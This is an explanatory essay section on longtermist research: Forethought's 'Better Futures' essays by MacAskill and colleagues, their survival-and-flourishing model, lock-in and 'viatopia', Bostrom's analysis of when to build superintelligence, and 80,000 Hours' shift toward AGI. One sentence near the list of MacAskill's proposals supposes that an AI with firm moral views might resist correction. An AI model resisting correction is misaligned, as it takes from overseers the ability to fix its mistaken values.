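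By October 2026 Forethought's *About us* page listed 13 staff. The group is a non-profit company in Oxford, still funded by private individuals. Its researchers expect AI that can replace human scientists to produce "a century's worth of progress compressed into years". They study the problems this would cause other than misaligned AI, such as who would control an automated army and what rights conscious software should have. Forethought compares its style to that of Bostrom's former institute and has worked with Toby Ord and Eric Drexler, both former researchers there.

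Forethought's *Donate* page says that the group's research has influenced AI companies' plans and 80,000 Hours' list of the most important problems. The group has an obvious interest in making such claims. *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*, by one of its researchers, is more cautious. The researcher worries that the group is "a bit of an echo chamber" and misses the quick feedback that comes from doing experiments.

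### Survival and flourishing

In August 2025 Forethought published "Better Futures", a series of essays that MacAskill wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell. Most longtermists had concentrated on preventing existential catastrophe, as Bostrom's maxipok rule recommends. *Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) develops Beckstead's point that improving the futures in which humanity survives may be about as important as preventing catastrophe.

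His model has two parts. Surviving (*S*) is the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value. Flourishing (*F*) is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one, as a share of the best future it could realistically achieve. The expected value of the future is then

*S* × *F*.

MacAskill's example uses an 80% chance of survival and, if we survive, a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, figures he says are close to his own views. The expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but ensuring that survival led to the best future would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising the future's value if we survive from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good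 as removing all the risk, because 0.8 × 0.125 is also 10%.

The ratio depends heavily on the two starting figures. MacAskill and Trammell (2025) consider a range of estimates in *The Basic Case for Better Futures*.

| Chance of survival | Value of the future if humanity survives | Gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
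| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

Their own best guess is a ratio of about 100. The ratio compares the sizes of the two problems and doesn't measure how much progress anyone could make on either.

MacAskill and Trammell also argue that preventing a catastrophe is worth less than it seems, because the worlds that need saving tend to be badly run. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In a well-run world, the risk of catastrophe is 2% and survival leads to a future worth 19% of the best. In a badly run world, the risk is 38% and the future is worth 1%. Across both, the average risk is 20% and the average future is worth 10%, as in MacAskill's example. But if someone does prevent a catastrophe, the chance that it happened in the badly run world is

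0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.02) = 95%,

so the future they save is worth only 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19%, or 1.9% of the best. MacAskill and Trammell admit that the correlation could run the other way in some cases.

MacAskill's other reason is that another species or aliens might replace us. He thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. On those guesses, human extinction would leave the region empty only about a quarter of the time. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75% less than longtermists usually assume, provided that the replacements would do as well as we would. The argument would weaken Parfit's claim about the last 1% of humanity, but nobody has good evidence about how often intelligent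 life evolves.

MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. People already want to stay alive and will probably pay more to do so as the dangers become obvious, while hardly anyone cares how a later civilisation uses other star systems.

That lack of interest is also a reason to doubt the work can succeed. A foundation can stockpile masks or pay for alignment research by itself, but rules on digital minds or space need agreement between governments. Establishing AI safety as a field took many years, and superintelligence might arrive before a new field could achieve anything. MacAskill and Trammell concede that "if the case for work on Flourishing fails, it probably fails here".

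### Why a near-best future may be hard to reach

MacAskill's figure of 10% needs a defence because a rich, peaceful and free world sounds much better than that. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes such a world, called "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, war has ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. It argues that even this world might fall far short of a "eutopia", a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one.

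One reason is that a single moral mistake could make the future lose most of its value, even if nobody living at the time noticed it. Suppose most future minds are digital. If people own them like other software, this may be slavery on an enormous scale. If digital minds can vote and their numbers grow quickly, they will soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values are especially important. Neither policy is safe on every reasonable moral view. People could make similar mistakes about what makes a life go well, how many people there should be, or who may claim the resources of space.

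Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this by treating the value of the future as several scores multiplied together. Their published figures fit a model with five scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average score is 0.5, but the average value of the future is

0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03,

while the best one in a thousand futures reach about 0.48. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth is worth only 0.03, although its average score is 0.73.

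The result depends on multiplying the scores. If they were added, one bad score out of five could reduce the value by at most a fifth. A reader's review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best. Work on flourishing, however hard, would then look astronomically more important than work on survival. The model shows how a nearly good future could lose most of its value, but it cannot support a particular figure such as 10%, because nobody has a principled way to count the factors.

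The review also objects that multiplying positive scores can never give a negative result, although a future full of misery could be worse than extinction. This omission is serious because if the expected value of surviving were negative, making survival more likely would do harm. MacAskill accepts that preventing astronomical suffering might be the top priority under some values, but his series is mostly about making good futures better.

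Moorhouse and MacAskill are also pessimistic because the reachable universe is so large. If value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, as it does on the total view, a near-best future has to use most of the 20 billion galaxies within reach. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a near-best future is also hard to reach on most theories that set a limit on how good things can get. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which probably contains many other civilisations, humanity's share is so small that doubling it still almost doubles the good humanity adds. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, but good and bad things count separately, a small amount of suffering can cancel much of the good. They find only a narrow group of theories on which a near-best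 future is easy to reach, and they think those theories have other serious problems.

Many readers will still reject the conclusion because of what it implies about risk. Moorhouse and MacAskill define a future as worth less than half as much as eutopia if an even chance of eutopia or extinction would be better. If a near-best future is hard to reach, we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of any of many futures that would seem wonderful to us. They grant that this is not intuitively obvious. Someone who would refuse the gamble must put *F* above 60% for those futures. If the chance of survival is 80%, the problem of flourishing is then at most about 2.7 times as large as the problem of survival.

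### Whether anyone can steer the far future

Even if very few possible futures are great, people can still reach one by aiming for it. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares a great future to an aeroplane. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, but flight is common because engineers designed for it. Future people might likewise come to agree on what is valuable and pursue it, or people with different values might trade. For instance, those who mainly want to protect nature on Earth could give up their claims to distant galaxies in return for that protection. MacAskill thinks neither agreement nor trade is likely to get us to a near-best future by default.

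In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill responds to the worry, which Christian Tarsney had modelled, that later events will erase the effects of our efforts. He agrees that values and institutions have changed constantly, but he expects them to settle into a lasting state. In the past, rulers died, could not choose their successors' values, and lost power to rivals or new inventions. After AGI, he argues, a ruler might live indefinitely and design citizens who would never want to rebel. Once a civilisation had discovered nearly everything, no new invention would threaten it. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first might keep them permanently.

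In Tarsney's formula, *r* is the annual chance that something cancels our influence, and MacAskill predicts that it will fall close to zero. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future might be, and he attributes most of that reduction to events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

He also has a good reply to people who think that extinction is the only thing we can predictably affect. If misaligned AI took over, it would probably build a civilisation of its own. Anyone who wants to prevent this for the sake of the far future must therefore believe that a human civilisation would be better than a machine one. MacAskill sees no strong reason to trust that judgement while refusing to compare, say, a world led by the United States with one led by China. But the first comparison may be easier, since some AI systems might care about nothing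 of value.

Lock-in need not happen all at once. MacAskill imagines a world government that can probably hold power for ten years. It uses that time to secure another 20 years, then another 40, and so on, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Twenty such periods would last about ten million years. But if the government had a 95% chance of getting through each period, it would survive all twenty with a probability of

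0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%,

and at 99% the figure would be about 82%. For lock-in to last much longer than that, each new period has to be safer than the one before.

We also need to know whether a lasting effect will be good. MacAskill's clearest example is preventing a global dictatorship. He argues that people who seize absolute power are more likely than most to be cruel, and that they never have to listen to anyone who disagrees with them.

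MacAskill writes in *How to Make the Future Better* that the case for this work "stands or falls" with what people can actually do. He describes his suggestions as potential actions only. They include:

- stopping small groups from using AI to seize power
- giving advanced AI good values on which it can reflect, as well as making it accept correction
- deciding what rights digital minds should have
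- agreeing rules for space before anyone claims its resources.

MacAskill warns that a country or company with a temporary lead could capture up to a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun, and then outgrow every rival without fighting a war.

Some of these proposals depend on longtermism much more than others. Almost everyone has reason to prevent an AI-assisted coup, but few people would spend money now on deciding how to divide up distant galaxies unless they cared about the far future. The proposal about values is also risky, because an AI system with firm moral views might resist correction if those views were mistaken.

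### Viatopia

If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, nobody today can describe the best future, and aiming at a detailed plan would be dangerous. Speaking as a moral philosopher, MacAskill admitted on the 80,000 Hours podcast, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." In *Viatopia* (2026), he recommends aiming for an intermediate state, which he calls viatopia ("by way of this place"), from which society is on track for a near-best future, "whatever that might look like". Similarly, someone lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground before deciding where to go.

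MacAskill presents viatopia as an alternative to two other approaches. Utopians choose a final destination, but most past utopias look terrible to later generations. Others, following Karl Popper, solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill thinks the second approach will not be enough when AI creates many urgent problems at once, because people will need a way to choose between them.

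MacAskill's provisional description of viatopia draws on John Rawls, the American philosopher who listed goods, such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever their other aims. MacAskill proposes similar goods for a whole society, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and use decision procedures that favour better arguments. The Long Reflection, which he and Ord had promoted earlier, is one version of viatopia.

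People with very different values could accept most of this list, but it does not settle the conflicts between its items. MacAskill asks whether society should speed AI up to cure disease and create wealth, or slow it down to gain wisdom and security, and both sides could appeal to his list. He also wants the arrangement to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it, which is the limited form of lock-in he had already accepted in *What We Owe the Future*. If the people who set it up chose the wrong rules for debate, later generations might find those rules very hard to change.

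### Bostrom, Ord, Karnofsky, Beckstead and 80,000 Hours

Nick Bostrom had published his own book about a future that goes well, *Deep Utopia*, in March 2024. He supposes that people have built superintelligence safely and govern it well, so machines can do everything better than humans, including bringing up children. He then asks what would give human lives purpose. His answers include pleasure, rich experience, activities people enjoy for their own sake, and challenges they set one another, such as games that ban machines. MacAskill is more concerned with how society could choose between possible futures than with how people would spend their time in one.

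Since leaving Oxford, Bostrom has continued his research at the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a small non-profit. In a 2026 working paper on the best time to build superintelligence, he deliberately sets the far future aside and counts only people now alive. They can expect to live for about 40 more years on average. He supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing, which would give them about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never to build it, and *p* is the chance that it kills everyone, building it increases life expectancy whenever

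(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever *p* is below about 97%.

Bostrom also discusses at length whether to delay AGI. If the risk today were 20%, for example, a ten-year delay would have to lower it to roughly 13% to increase average life expectancy, because about 7.5% of the people now alive will die in the next ten years. On the total view, as in "Astronomical Waste", a far smaller reduction would be enough to justify the delay. Bostrom suggests that under many assumptions the best plan would be to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. The paper considers only the interests of existing people, so it does not show that he has given up his earlier view.

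The others now do more practical work. Ord has written about how AI companies use computing power and what that means for regulation. If systems improve by thinking for longer instead of through larger training runs, rules based on the size of a training run could miss some of the most capable systems. Before joining Anthropic, Karnofsky promoted "if-then commitments", in which a company agrees in advance to have specified protections in place if its AI can do something dangerous, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. Nick Beckstead, who once argued that shaping the far future was overwhelmingly important, now runs the Secure AI Project, which works on laws to make AI companies manage severe risks.

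80,000 Hours has also narrowed its focus. By 2020 it ranked existential risks among the most important problems for its readers to work on. In April 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well, because it thought AGI might come by 2030.

### Whether they still argue from the far future

MacAskill still focuses on the long term, writing in the introduction to "Better Futures" that we have special obligations to people alive now but that "long-term consequences are important, too". However, the word "longtermism" does not appear on Forethought's mission page. Forethought justifies its research there by saying that much more capable AI may come soon and create "critical challenges" for everyone. Karnofsky's commitments and Beckstead's proposed laws likewise do not depend on any premise about people not yet born.

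This doesn't mean any of them has abandoned longtermism. Most of them believe AGI may arrive within a few years, so they can warn of the danger directly, without an argument about future people that Scott Alexander considered roundabout.

The far future still matters to the choice between MacAskill's two aims. He says that obligations to the present generation generally favour work on survival. Someone who cares only about people alive today would support efforts to prevent an AI takeover or a dictatorship, but would have much less reason to spend money on rules for distant star systems.
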